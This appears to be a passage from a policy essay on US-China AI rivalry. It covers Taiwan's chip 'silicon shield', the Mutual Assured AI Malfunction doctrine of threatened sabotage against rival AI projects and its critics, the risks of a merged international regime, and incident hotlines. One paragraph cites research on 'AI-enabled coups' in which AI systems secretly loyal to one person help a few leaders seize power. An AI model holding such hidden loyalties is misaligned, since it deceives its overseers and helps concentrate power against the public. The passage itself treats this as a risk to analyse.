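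*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, replies that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt the West's AI supply more than China's. Epoch's production estimates for 2026 support this. If a war cut Nvidia's output by 90% and left Huawei's unchanged, Huawei would go from producing less than 4% as much as Nvidia to producing 38% as much.

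But the chips already in American data centres would keep working, so the American lead in total computing power would shrink much more slowly. China also uses chips for many things besides AI, and its economy is much more exposed to a chip shortage than America's is. An invasion might therefore help China in the AI race while badly damaging the rest of its economy.

Whether the shield deters China depends on which of these matters more to Beijing. Export controls weaken the shield, because China loses less from the destruction of factories whose best chips it can't buy. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their survival, those factories might even give them a reason to attack.

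TSMC has been moving some advanced production abroad. It plans to open another plant in Arizona sooner than expected, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025). In a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (Pollard and Brown, 2026) cites an industry estimate that the United States could have at least 28% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity.

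DW reports that Taiwan's opposition party, the Kuomintang, has accused the president of letting a foreign government weaken the island's "silicon shield", the protection its chip industry gives it against attack. Hsu (2022) likewise argued that TSMC could spread its factories only so far before Taiwan lost that protection. By contrast, the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* predicts that closer ties between American and Taiwanese companies will strengthen the shield.

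Moving chip production to the United States would probably give it less reason to defend Taiwan for its chips, but would also give China less to gain by attacking Taiwan to slow American AI. With 28% of advanced capacity, the United States would still need many foreign chips, so both effects would be partial.

It is hard to test whether Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese invasion, because China has had other reasons not to invade and didn't invade in the decades before TSMC existed. Chips are probably an additional reason for Beijing to be cautious, but a weak one to rely on if Beijing thinks it is losing a race it must win.

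### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes how rivals might restrain each other without a common regime. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to threaten sabotage against any foreign AI project that endangers their survival. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone controlled a superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might overcome even their nuclear deterrents. No promise to use it peacefully would reassure them, which is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. Rivals would therefore want to disable the project before it succeeded, and could start with covert interference and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. This threat,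 known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), differs from nuclear deterrence because it is a threat to stop the dangerous project itself rather than to punish an attack afterwards.

Their main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They hope the threats would discourage such projects for some years, until governments could agree on limits and verify them.

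Critics doubt that governments would recognise the moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. But Amodei says AI systems already speed up the development of their successors, with people still taking part, so it would be hard to say when that process had become a recursion.

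MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the plan is circular, because a government would use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI also thinks sabotage would usually delay a project rather than end it. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going more slowly. MIRI suggests drawing red lines earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These activities are easier to observe, but restricting them would also delay some useful AI.

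Another objection is that a government loses about as much by stopping a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the government would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. They also say that critics blame MAIM for instability that a race to superintelligence would cause anyway.

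That last reply is only partly convincing, because an open threat of sabotage makes accidents harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody proves who did it. But if a Chinese data centre failed by accident while the United States was openly preparing sabotage, China would have good reason to suspect an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats an earlier warning that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

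Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small advances, so that no single moment would justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could produce a decisive lead within months or years. In effect, they disagree about whether the sudden or the gradual shift in the Fearon example is closer to reality.

Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with Mazarr about defences. They think a state that heavily protects its AI projects and refuses to negotiate would confirm its rivals' fears. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's projects, and to spread out and protect their own so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making AI facilities more resilient. While progress is gradual, Mazarr's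 approach looks safer than threatening sabotage. But if one country made a sudden leap, its rival would have little reason to trust the promise.

### What could go wrong with a single regime

A merged regime might not remove the threat of force. MIRI says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI in 2023, wanted participating countries to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. The threat would then serve to enforce agreed rules, but governments could still disagree about whether someone had broken them.

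Inspections could themselves cause disputes. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Under a treaty, a report of a secret training run would become an accusation of breach rather than just a matter for the intelligence agencies, and a government that ignored it might look weak. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States accused Iraq of breaching its disarmament obligations, but later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

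Vaynman and Volpe suggest a narrower arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance by running the two on different hardware. This would avoid some inspections, and it would also leave important decisions to the states and companies that are already strongest.

A single regime could also apply the same mistake everywhere. Suppose it adopted South Korea's compute threshold, and a developer found a way to train a dangerous model just below it. No country's rules would then require a safety test. Today the EU's lower threshold would normally cover that model, though the developer could avoid the EU's rules by not selling it in Europe.

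Concentrated power is another danger, especially if the regime included a joint project to build frontier models, as Belfield proposed. Fearon cites research on "AI-enabled coups", in which a few leaders could use AI systems secretly loyal to one person to take power. If someone captured the only project at the frontier, rival projects might be too weak to resist. Governments would also compete for control of any body that decided who could have chips. A regime that only inspected national projects would carry less of this risk.

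### What separate regimes could do with an incident channel

The United States and China could reduce the danger of misreading an accident without merging their rules. A working incident channel could provide much of the protection against accidents that a merged regime would, if the two countries settled the details missing from their September 2026 texts.

Washington could also make a future cut-off less frightening by tightening its export controls in small steps, though this would give China time to stockpile chips. The two governments could still cooperate to keep AI-designed biological and chemical weapons from terrorists. Fearon sees a common interest here like the one that led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate against nuclear proliferation.

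These measures would do much less to reduce the motive to strike before a rival pulls ahead. Governments can use a hotline to explain why an AI agent entered a hospital network, but a hotline can't make a promise not to exploit a decisive lead credible. If AI progress became sudden enough to create such a lead, the two governments would need to limit that progress in ways each could verify, and an incident channel can't replace that part of a merged regime.
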